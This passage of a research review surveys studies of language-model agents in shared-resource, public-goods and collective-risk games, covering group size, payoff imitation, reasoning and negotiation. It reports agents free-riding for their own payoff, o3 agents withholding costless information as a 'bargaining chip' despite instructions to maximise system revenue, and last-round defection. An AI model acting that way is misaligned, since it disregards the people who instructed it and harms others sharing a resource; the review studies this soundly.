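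Willis and colleagues had claimed more broadly, in the abstract of their first version (February 2026), that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. They compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini with three models that anyone can download: DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. In the shared-resource game, Claude, Gemini and GPT came close to the worst possible result unless most agents were instructed to put collective gain first. Llama and Mistral did better, and Willis and colleagues linked this to the finding in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games.

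The February results support that claim only weakly. Mistral wrote almost the same strategies whether its instructions were to exploit the others or to cooperate with them, so it probably did better because it failed to follow the exploitative instructions. Llama and Mistral also could not turn some of their strategies into working code, and the researchers suspected that the remaining strategies were simpler. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model too, yet its groups did well in the public goods game even when every agent had exploitative instructions.

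The revised version includes no older models, so it cannot show a decline from one generation to the next. Its Gemini model, which is newer than the one in the February version, did best of the three under selfish instructions. However, the old and new Gemini results are not directly comparable, because the revision also changed the wording of the instructions from "exploitative" to "selfish" and its synonyms.

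### When users copy what pays

The groups with only collective instructions did well because the researchers had assigned the instructions. In practice, people choose their own agents and instructions, and they may copy whoever seems to be doing best. Willis and colleagues simulated this with payoff-based imitation, in which users copy the set-ups that earned others more. A set-up is a model plus an instruction, such as Claude with a selfish instruction.

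The simulation has 512 users. In each generation, their agents play four games in groups of 4 or 64. Users then compare payoffs and may adopt a set-up that did better than their own. A number called the selection strength determines how strongly they respond to the difference. A standard formula for this kind of copying is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−sΔ)),

where p is the probability of copying another user, Δ is how much more that user earned, and s is the selection strength. If s is close to zero, users copy at random. With s = 1 and a difference of one unit, they copy 73 percent of the time, and with s = 4 they copy 98 percent of the time.

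The results below are welfare efficiencies, which are the group's total payoff rescaled so that 0 percent is the worst possible outcome and 100 percent is the best. The middle column shows results from the main experiment.

| Game and group size | Weak selection (0.25) | Main setting (1) | Strong selection (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource, 4 agents | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Shared resource, 64 agents | 24% | 15% | 8% |
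| Public goods, 4 agents | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| Public goods, 64 agents | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| Collective risk, 4 agents | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Collective risk, 64 agents | 26% | 23% | 24% |

In the public goods game, efficiency equals the share of agents that contribute, so that share fell from about two-thirds to almost zero. The 23 percent in the collective-risk game is slightly below the 24 percent that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. That score is above zero because the worst outcome is for 31 agents to contribute when 32 are needed, which wastes their contributions. At this size, groups with mostly selfish agents never reached the target.

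The difference between small and large groups is too big and too consistent across settings to be an artifact of the chosen selection strength. It also hardly changed when each agent played sixteen games per generation instead of four. In the February version, which had six models and a different copying rule, efficiency in the shared-resource game fell even further, from 73 percent in groups of 4 to 5 percent in groups of 64.

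Group size affects the incentive to overharvest partly by changing how often collective agents end up in the same group. Within any group, an agent that harvests intensively earns more than a restrained one. Collective agents can still earn more on average if they are often grouped together, because groups without selfish members do much better. If half of all users choose collective instructions, one in sixteen groups of four will contain only collective agents. This almost never happens in groups of 64. Those groups all have a similar mix, so users see selfish agents earning more in every group.

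Small groups also gave selfish agents a reason to hold back. Under strong selection, only 12 percent of users in groups of four ended up with collective instructions in the shared-resource game. Efficiency still reached 94 percent because most users had switched to selfish Gemini agents, which preserve the stock reasonably well in groups of that size. In groups of 64, most users ended up with selfish GPT or Claude agents, and efficiency was 8 percent.

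The simulation probably makes copying too easy, because users can see what others earn and it leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. The game also has a known length of 20 rounds, and the selfish strategies almost always defect in the last one. In the shared-resource game, all three models wrote strategies for the word "collective" that were closer to their selfish ones than to those they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial", so a user who asks for a cooperative agent might not get one.

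### Size or incentive

The larger groups in this experiment also had weaker incentives to cooperate. In a public goods game, the marginal per-capita return is what a contributor gets back from each unit it puts in. Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2, so the return in a group of n agents is 2/n, which is 0.5 for 4 agents and 0.03 for 64. An agent that contributes one unit therefore loses half of it in the group of 4 and almost all of it in the group of 64.

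The other two games change in a similar way. In the collective-risk game, a contribution matters only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contribution short. If each of the others contributes with probability one half, the chance of this is 38 percent in a group of 4 and 10 percent in a group of 64. In the shared-resource game, an agent that harvests intensively for one round gains 2 units. If everyone is restrained afterwards, it later loses about 0.7 units in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64 because the stock is smaller. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of having more agents from that of giving each a smaller stake.

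Lack of patience is a less likely explanation. Suppose that all agents in the public goods game contribute until someone defects, and then never contribute again. With an indefinite number of rounds, this threat keeps a selfish agent contributing if b ≥ (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.33 for 4 agents and 0.49 for 64. A large group needs only slightly more patience, just as it did in the lake with small boats. But it needs much more agreement, because the threat works only if all 64 agents use the same strategy and none of them ever defects by mistake. Independently written programs with a mixture of instructions don't meet those conditions.

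The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups will rarely provide a public good voluntarily because each member's contribution makes so little difference. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) reports experiments with people that varied the number of players and the marginal return from contributing separately. Larger groups did worse when the return fell as the group grew, but the results did not support an effect of group size alone.

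*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended this to groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people, with marginal returns between 0.04 and 0.75. According to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10 when the return was 0.3, but size made no significant difference when it was 0.75. If AI agents behaved similarly, the weaker incentive would explain the fall from 65 to 4 percent, and a larger group with the same incentive might have done better.

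But the multiplier equals the individual return times the number of players, so no experiment can enlarge the group while holding both constant. At a return of 0.3, a player loses 0.7 units for each unit contributed in a group of any size, whereas full cooperation multiplies everyone's money by 1.2 in a group of 4 and by 30 in a group of 100. People may have contributed more in the large groups because they had so much more to gain if everyone contributed.

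Wang and Zudenkova (2014) model a repeated public goods game in which some members are temporarily unable to contribute. In the model, a larger group strengthens the temptation to free-ride, but its scale also strengthens the incentive to cooperate. On balance, adding members favors cooperation in relatively small groups and free-riding in relatively large ones.

The relevant comparison depends on the resource. The individual incentive to cooperate weakens as the group grows, both in GovSim's lake, where the stock is fixed, and in an online service that adds capacity for every new user. For such resources, the large-group results of Willis and colleagues are a better guide than the human experiments that held the return constant. The human experiments are more useful for judging whether a large group could cooperate if somebody restored that incentive. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 32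 in groups of 64 AI agents would test this directly, because it would bring the return back to 0.5.

### Size without a conflict of interest

Group size can change the behaviour of language models even when incentives stay the same. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain if they choose the same word and lose if they don't. No agent can gain at another's expense, and the payoff from a match does not depend on population size. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and all agents in a population are copies of one model.

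To study large populations, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then ran simulations from those probabilities. They did this for four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Small populations could settle on either word because chance agreements early on spread quickly. As the population grew, one word won more often. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word.

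That size varied from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. Populations did not always settle on the word that single agents preferred. Individual Llama agents favoured one word in one pair, but populations of six or more moved towards the other. Individual agents from all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", yet populations settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two.

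The naming-game results suggest a problem with extrapolating from groups of five. In a population of identical agents, a slight tendency that is often obscured by chance in a small group may determine the outcome in a large one. If the same happens with shared resources, a model that preserves the stock in half of its five-agent runs might almost always preserve it in a population of thousands, or almost always destroy it. The results cannot predict whether a large group will overharvest, because agents in a naming game have no stock to exhaust and gain nothing by defecting.

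## When stronger reasoning leads agents to free-ride

Better reasoning may end an agent's restraint if the agent keeps to its share of a resource only because it has not noticed that it could gain by taking more. Since 2025, several studies have compared models that reason at length with models that do not, mostly in public goods games. The reasoning models often free-ride more, which is surprising given their good results in GovSim.

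Agents can ruin a shared resource by failing to plan or by choosing to defect. The weaker models in GovSim failed to plan. They emptied the lake even though this left them worse off, and they often stopped overfishing once they knew how much they could sustainably catch. An agent that chooses to defect understands the game and expects to earn more by taking more than its share. Knowing the sustainable catch would not stop it, but a fine might. Both kinds of agent empty the lake, so telling them apart requires knowing what they stood to gain.

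### A group with sanctions and a group without

*Corrupted by Reasoning*, by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, adapts an experiment that economists had run with people. Seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens, and decides how many to contribute to its group's pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. Every agent also gets another 20 tokens each round, which members of one group can spend on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gives another member one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three from another member. The other group has no sanctions. The agents cannot talk, they get new labels every round, and their instructions do not set a goal.

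If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. An agent that considers only the current round and expects no sanctions should therefore contribute nothing. In the table, an agent counts as free-riding in a round if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (tokens) | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Payoff per round (tokens) |
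|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

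The o1 and o3-mini models are OpenAI's early reasoning models, and all of them contributed less than any of the four ordinary models. But only the o1 models free-rode in more than half of their decisions. At low and medium effort, o3-mini's agents mostly paid in the same middling amount whatever the others did, and its average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning. (The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, because those models were expensive. The others come from five.)

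The free-riders did not get rich. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. It follows from the rules that the average payoff per round is

40 + 0.6c − 4p,

where c is the average contribution and p the average number of tokens an agent spends on punishment. GPT-4o's agents earned the most because they hardly ever punished. The o1-mini agents earned slightly less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished at all. At high effort, o3-mini's agents contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini's but lost over 10 tokens each per round to punishment.

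The agents also had to explain their decisions, and the researchers used GPT-4o to categorize the explanations. Agents from the cooperative models argued for cooperation in 92 percent of their explanations of how much they contributed. Agents whose cooperation collapsed, mostly those running on o1-mini, argued for cooperation in 28 percent of theirs and openly described free-riding in another 28 percent. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

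Cooperative agents talked about payoffs just as readily. A Llama agent explained that a full contribution would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, this is wrong within a single round, because the contributor loses 0.77 for every token contributed, although the agent also hoped its generosity would earn it rewards. If the explanation reflects the agent's actual reasoning, some of Llama's cooperation came from an error that a better reasoner would not make.

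### Adding reasoning to one model

The ordinary and reasoning models in this experiment differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by having one model, GPT-4o, write out its reasoning before answering. Four players had 100 points each and could put all or none of them into a pot that was doubled and shared equally, so each contributor got back half of its own contribution. The instructions did not specify whether more rounds would follow. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it had to work through 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered the contribution rate by 58 percent.

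In one example, the model compared the consequences of cooperating and defecting, and ended by "maximizing self-interest". Comparing outcomes requires some standard for which one is better, and here the model used its own payoff. It may also have recognised the problem from introductions to game theory, which teach that defection is the rational choice in such games.

Li and Shirado then compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models from five developers, again with 100 trials each. Besides the public goods game, they used a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has no say.

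| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods: contributed | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Dictator game: share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |
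| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 64% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 10% |

The reasoning versions cooperated less in every comparison. In the dictator game, they gave less because they put more weight on their own points. Better prediction of other players cannot explain the drop, since the partner in that game cannot respond. The Claude and Qwen comparisons are the cleanest because each tests the same model with reasoning on and off, but their results differ widely. With reasoning on, contributions to the public good fell by 6 percentage points for Claude and 64 for Qwen.

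Three more games tested whether a model would pay to punish someone who had behaved unfairly. The reasoning versions from OpenAI, Google and Qwen punished less in all three. The reasoning versions from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished less in one game and more in the other two.

Li and Shirado tested how reasoning affects a group by having GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds in groups of four. A group that always contributed would gain 4,000 points. Four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 on average, while four o1 agents gained 740. Each o1 agent that replaced a GPT-4o agent lowered the group's total. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their partners at first because they kept their points while the others contributed. The GPT-4o agents then contributed less and less, which reduced the o1 agents' advantage.

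### Withholding help that costs nothing

In these games, a defector keeps something for itself. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that motive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information and work on tasks that need four pieces. An agent earns $10,000 for every task it completes. Agents can ask each other for missing pieces, and the sender keeps its own copy and pays nothing. A public directory lists who holds what. Every agent has instructions to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

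A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent of that and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 percent. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent, compared with 50 percent for the weaker o3-mini. Across eight models, the correlation between performance and general capability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The study therefore provides almost no evidence that stronger models cooperate either better or worse.

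Its more valuable result comes from automating one half of the exchange at a time. When the software answered all requests, o3's groups reached 95 percent of the maximum, so they knew how to ask for information and finish tasks. When the software made the requests and the agents only had to answer, o3's groups reached 15 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's groups showed the opposite pattern, reaching 26 percent when the software answered requests and 86 percent when it made them, so those agents were willing to share information but bad at requesting it and finishing tasks.

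(The figures for o3-mini are harder to interpret. In the normal version its agents answered 95 percent of requests, yet the groups' output fell from 50 to 17 percent of the maximum when the software took over the asking, which should have made the task easier. Automation may have changed how the agents behaved, perhaps by confronting them with many more requests.)

Rational defection does not explain this failure. A selfish agent has no reason to withhold information, because it loses nothing by sending it, and an obedient agent has a reason to send it. An agent might hope to trade its information for something, and o3's agents wrote about a "bargaining chip" and about waiting for replies before sending anything. Explicit language about withholding or leverage appeared in 39 percent of their private notes, and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. But their partners were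 copies that bargained in the same way, and each o3 agent completed between three and four tasks of a possible twenty. Withholding would make sense if an agent wanted to finish ahead of the others, but nobody had asked it to do that.

The agents seem to have mistaken a cooperative task for a negotiation. They could do every part of the task, so this is not a failure to plan in GovSim's sense either. Small changes corrected much of the problem. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent almost tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Explicitly telling o3 to ask, send and submit, without changing the payoffs, raised its output by 83 percent.

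### Cooperation by habit

Models can also cooperate at high rates without responding to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in the collective-risk game. They kept the original experiment's rules, with six players, 40 units each and a target of 120, and varied the risk of disaster in steps from 0 to 100 percent. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20.

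If everyone pays a fair share of 20 units, each player is certain to keep 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster, which averages 40(1 − p). To get the highest average payoff, a group should therefore pay nothing when p is below one half and exactly 20 each when p is above it. People respond to the risk, as none of the human groups reached the target at a 10 percent risk, compared with half at 90 percent.

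Four of the five models paid about the same at every risk above zero, and Grok overpaid throughout. At zero risk, where a payment helps nobody, Claude still paid 20.9 units on average, Gemini 20.0, Qwen 18.0 and Grok 37.4. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing, and it went back to the usual share at a risk of 10 percent. When Huynh and colleagues asked in separate conversations which strategy would earn more, Claude, Gemini and GPT usually answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their payments did not, except for GPT's at zero risk. Similarly, Llama-3-70B could calculate the limit in GovSim but did not use it.

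The original instructions called the shared pool a "climate account" and said the group must reach its target. Replacing this with neutral wording made little difference, but adding a sentence that said only the player's own final cash mattered had more effect. Claude's payments at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, though both still paid about 20 at a risk of 10 percent. A very cautious player might do the same, because a disaster would leave it with nothing. Only GPT-5.6 Luna began to adjust its payments to the size of the risk, paying 8 units at 10 percent and 20 at 90 percent.

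The agents did react to each other. When partners were scripted to always pay the same amount, the partners' behaviour explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in payments for every model except Grok, while the risk explained at most 5 percent. Claude and Gemini stopped paying once the group had reached its target or could no longer reach it. GPT paid only half its usual share when grouped with five Grok agents that overpaid. Qwen and Grok often kept paying after the outcome was settled. No belief about their partners could justify this, but they may have lost track of the total because the game did not display it.

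Such habits can survive even when users copy whatever earns most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this imitation using the payoffs from their games. In a population of six, which is a single group, imitation favoured Qwen, because whoever contributes least in a group always ends up ahead of the others. In a population of 30 that met in random groups of six, it favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its fair share, as long as the risk was moderate or high. With several groups, agents that save their own group can do better than agents in groups that fail. Adding agents therefore did not hurt cooperation here, but each agent still played in a group of six, unlike those of Willis and colleagues.

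### Why reasoning models can still preserve a lake

In GovSim, van Erven and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than other models of similar size. Both that result and the free-riding can come from agents getting better at pursuing their own payoff. When five GovSim agents share a lake for a year, a selfish agent that trusts the others earns more by holding back than by emptying the lake. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a selfish agent that considers only one round free-rides, because it ends up with 50 more points by not contributing, whatever the others do.

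Comparisons within a single model fit this explanation. Extended reasoning helped Rehm's groups avoid starvation in a harvesting game, but it reduced Qwen3's contributions to zero in the public goods game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a control game in which cooperation was the better choice for each player, whatever the other did. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated in that game, while the older non-reasoning models were less consistent.

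Announcing the last round also tests whether a model cooperates only out of self-interest, because a selfish player then has no future gains to protect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, each lasting ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. De Melo and colleagues also found that some of the newer models defected in the last round while others kept cooperating. GovSim has no announced end, so a model that defects only in a known last round could still get a perfect score. If that model had good reason to think the next month was the last, or if it shared the lake with nineteen others, the same planning would favour emptying the lake.

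But selfish planning explains the free-riding less well when the game has many rounds. As in the games of Willis and colleagues, the threat of never contributing again after a defection can keep a selfish agent contributing. For n agents and a multiplier of m, the condition is

b ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1)),

where b is again the discount factor. The threshold is 0.33 for Li and Shirado's groups of four and 0.56 for the seven agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. An agent that expected just three more rounds would meet both conditions. The o1 agents that gained 740 points out of 4,000 therefore lost a great deal by their own standard, and so did the o1-mini agents that could have earned 52 tokens a round and earned 40.

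These agents were not necessarily making a mistake by free-riding. If the others will free-ride anyway, an agent that contributes alone only loses money, and mutual free-riding is as stable as mutual cooperation. Reasoning may have helped these agents see what they could gain in the current round without giving them a way to agree to cooperate, which GovSim's agents could do in a group chat. But one of o1-mini's results is hard to reconcile with careful planning over several rounds. Its average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4 when the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, even though a higher multiplier makes cooperation more valuable and easier to sustain. This result comes from a single run.

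Selfish planning also doesn't explain why agents withhold free information or pay to prevent a disaster that cannot happen. In GovSim, a selfish agent would keep the lake alive but try to take somewhat more than its share of the fish, and the survival rate cannot detect whether agents do this.

### Training and wording

Free-riding may come from how developers train these models and how researchers word the instructions, rather than from capability itself. Li and Shirado point out that many tests of reasoning resemble board games or exams, where success means outperforming others, and suggest that models may carry this competitive approach into games where everyone can gain. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could also teach a model to prefer equal shares, which would explain the behavior that Huynh and colleagues observed.

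The best evidence for this reply comes from Affonso's comparison of 25 models. They were about equally good at coordinating and at anticipating opponents, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 percent over a similar period. Both lines became more capable, so capability alone cannot have caused the opposite trends. Within a developer's range, stronger models often cooperated more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its larger models about 70 percent. GPT-5.4 did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6 percent.

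Claude Opus 4.6 also cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds, which a selfish planner would not do. Affonso notes that the model may value cooperation for its own sake or may not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

Cooperation also depends on how the game is worded and how much of its history the agent is shown. When *Corrupted by Reasoning* presented the same game as a community project, o1-mini free-rode in 46 percent of its decisions instead of 69 percent. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, without explicit reasoning, cooperated anywhere from 1 to 91 percent of the time, depending on how many past rounds it was shown. *Coopshift* (2026) attributes part of this sensitivity to post-training.

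Reasoning still matters alongside training and wording. With no new training, GPT-4o contributed in 96 trials without reasoning first but in only 33 when it had to reason first. Its earlier training may explain why its reasoning ended in self-interest, but having to reason made it act on that self-interest much more often. When a developer adds reasoning to a cooperative model, the model may stop being cooperative, as Qwen3 did, or stay mostly cooperative, as Claude 3.7 did, and testing the version without reasoning will not predict which.

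## What negotiation achieves and how it changes with group size

The reasoning models that free-rode in public goods games could not talk to each other, whereas GovSim's agents have a group chat after every catch. Agents that foresee a collapse might use such a chat to agree on how to avoid it.

If a lake holds 80 tons of fish, an agent that works out the new limit of 40 tons can tell the other four, so the group needs only one competent planner. This helps less if all five run on the same model, since they will probably all know the limit or all miss it. Once they know the limit, the agents can agree on a division, such as 8 tons each. After the moderator announces the catches, they can object to anyone who took more and warn that they will respond if it happens again.

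### Promises that nobody enforces

Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they bind nobody and sending them does not itself change anyone's reward. A GovSim agent's reward is the amount it catches. If four agents keep to 10 tons each and the fifth takes the remaining 60, the fifth's reward is 60 tons even if it had promised to take 10. Only a binding contract or law would make its reward depend on that promise.

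A promise can still change what agents expect of each other. With five agents and a year left, a selfish agent has good reason to hold back if it trusts the others to do the same, but not if it expects them to empty the lake this month. Promises can therefore keep all five from emptying the lake, provided the agents believe them.

This stops working in groups of more than eleven, where a selfish agent that expects to fish for a year catches more by emptying the lake while the others hold back. It gains more from cheating when the others trust each other enough to keep their promises. In a group of twenty, it would get 52.5 tons by breaking its promise while the others kept theirs, but only about 5 if everyone tried to empty the lake.

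Talk also does little to prevent small excesses. If one of five agents takes 14 tons instead of 10, and all five then share the cut needed to refill the lake, that agent still makes a net gain. A complaint alone doesn't take away that gain, although a model trained to be agreeable may give in to one anyway.

### GovSim without the group chat

Piatti and colleagues measured the effect of the chat by removing it for the four models that had preserved the resource in more than 10 percent of their runs: GPT-4o, Claude-3 Opus, GPT-4-turbo and Qwen-110B. Without the chat, the agents overused the resource by 22 percent more.

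The size of this effect is unclear because the 22 percent increase could be relative or in percentage points. With the chat, 10.8 percent of GPT-4o's harvests counted as over-usage. A relative increase would bring that to about 13 percent, which hardly matters, while an increase in percentage points would bring it to about 33 percent. Piatti and colleagues call the increase marked, which fits the larger figure better. The test also covers only models that were already fairly successful, since most others ruined the resource before their first conversation.

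To find out what the agents talked about, the researchers had GPT-4-turbo sort every utterance into one of eight types, which they grouped under three headings. Negotiation, which covers persuading, seeking consensus and disagreeing, made up 54 percent. Information, which covers sharing facts, pointing out problems and proposing solutions, made up 45 percent. The last 1 percent consisted of excuses and punishment. (The paper's introduction gives 21 percent for the effect on overuse and 62 percent for negotiation. The figures of 22 and 54 percent come from the results section, which describes the tests.)

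The split between negotiation and information is not very reliable. A suggestion that everyone take 10 tons could count as proposing a solution or as seeking consensus. One of the researchers labelled 100 utterances by hand and agreed with GPT-4-turbo's labels on 72 percent of them. The near absence of excuses and punishment is more informative. The agents used the chat mainly to agree on a limit, which in most conversations was at or below the sustainable one. GPT-4-turbo's agents often argued for taking less than they safely could. When one agent took far more than the limit, the others voiced concern, but that agent usually avoided the subject rather than argue for a larger share.

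### Numbers and slogans

Talk may be useful because it lets agents agree on a number. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* describes a game in which a group has to contribute to a project before it returns anything. An agent that looks only at its immediate return therefore waits for the others to contribute. If every agent waits, the project never starts, and the group never reaches the stage at which contributing would have been worthwhile.

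The experiment compared two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. The paper treats Qwen as the stronger reasoner and Llama as more intuitive and better at following instructions. Qwen's agents drifted towards free-riding and their groups stagnated, whereas Llama's agents contributed out of a vague altruism and reached the profitable stage. Groups that mixed different agents escaped stagnation more often. External incentives could fail early on, when resources were scarce.

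These results are weak evidence that rationality is the problem. The two models come from different developers and differ in much more than reasoning, and neither is a reasoning model. Their agents are also far less capable than current ones. An agent that planned several rounds ahead would see that the project eventually yields a net gain, so the deadlock may come from too little foresight.

Specific numerical commitments raised cooperation substantially and made it more stable, whereas slogans helped only a little. This result does not depend on how the paper labels the models. The paper attributes the difference to coordination and verification. In the fishery, if an agent says it will take 10 tons, the others can plan around that figure and compare it with the announced catch. If it says that everyone should fish responsibly, it can take 14 tons and claim to have kept its word. The result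 fits what Silverio et al. found about numbers in GovSim's universalization prompt.

### Copies that cannot talk

Five copies of one model might not need to talk, since each could predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a version of GovSim without the chat. The agents all ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with extended reasoning switched off, and differed only in their labels, A0 to A4. Each agent could see the current stock and everyone's catches from earlier months.

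The researchers prompted the agents to reason in different ways before choosing a catch. With theory of mind, an agent predicts what the others will take, corrects its beliefs by comparing earlier predictions with what happened, and chooses the best response. With theory of scene, the researchers' own approach, an agent uses the shared situation to work out what the task requires, without predicting what the others will do. In GovSim, the task requires the agents to split a resource that each of them depletes for the rest. The agent then derives a division for the whole group and takes the share assigned to its label.

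The table shows the group's total catch for these two approaches and three others, averaged over 50 games in each setting.

| What the agents do | Fishery | Pasture | River | Average catch | Months survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about the situation and act | 226 | 129 | 109 | 155 | 3.2 |
| Predict the others and respond | 357 | 144 | 122 | 207 | 3.9 |
| Test hypotheses about the others | 448 | 189 | 147 | 262 | 5.6 |
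| Reject arbitrary conventions | 525 | 257 | 244 | 342 | 7.1 |
| Derive a shared division | 550 | 254 | 397 | 400 | 10.2 |

A group that empties the resource in the first month catches 100 units, and one that takes the full sustainable amount for twelve months catches 600. Groups whose agents predicted each other's behavior caught 207 units, while groups whose agents worked out how to divide the resource caught 400, or 80 per agent.

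Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor result of prediction to the incentive to take from the lake before others do. Suppose an agent predicts that each of the other four will take 20 tons from a full lake. Its best response is to take the remaining 20, since nothing will be left next month. The other agents are copies of it, so they make the same prediction and the same choice, and together they empty the lake as predicted. If the agent had predicted 10 tons each, restraint would have been a sensible response. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't prevent collapse, because a group of copies can fulfill a pessimistic prediction as easily as an optimistic one.

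An agent among identical copies has a better option, which is to ask what would happen if every agent did the same (universalization). When the copies have the same instructions and information, the answer is close to a literal forecast. An agent that looks for its best response while treating the others' catches as fixed misses that the others are likely to choose as it does.

The winning prompt also told its agents that copies reading the same situation would arrive at the same division, and that each should take only its own share of anything more than one of them wanted. That comes close to telling them to cooperate. But when Yuan and colleagues added the same guidance to the prompt for predicting agents, the catch rose only from 207 to 247, so the guidance alone does not explain the difference. These predicting agents still based their final choice on what they expected the others to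 do.

Groups that worked out how to divide the resource could still exhaust it. In longer games with the pasture and the river, many groups took almost exactly the sustainable half for months, then all their agents made the same mistake at once and divided the entire stock among themselves in a single month. The experiment did not include groups with a chat, so it cannot show whether agreeing on a limit the month before would have prevented this.

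### From five agents to a hundred

Yuan and colleagues also increased the number of agents from 5 to 100 while keeping the resource at 100 units. The other approaches did worse as agents were added, and had almost completely failed by 50 agents. Groups that worked out how to divide the resource survived as long with 20 agents as with 5 in the fishery and the pasture, and lasted more than half of the game with 50. Because each agent's share shrank as the group grew, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

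In the first month, agents that simply reasoned about the situation often asked for half of the pasture, however many others shared it. That amount would be right for a shepherd with the pasture to itself. Agents that predicted the others' behavior expected heavy grazing and tried to get ahead of it. With 100 agents, more than a fifth of the group asked for at least half of the pasture that month under either approach, although one such request uses up the sustainable harvest for everyone.

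The agents had trouble keeping track of so many individuals. In groups of 100, the agents that predicted and responded named only 26 of the 99 others on average. In 37 percent of their decisions, the prediction was too long or garbled, so the software substituted a default move. The agents that tested hypotheses named 92 of the 99, and the software substituted a default move in 48 percent of their decisions for the same reasons.

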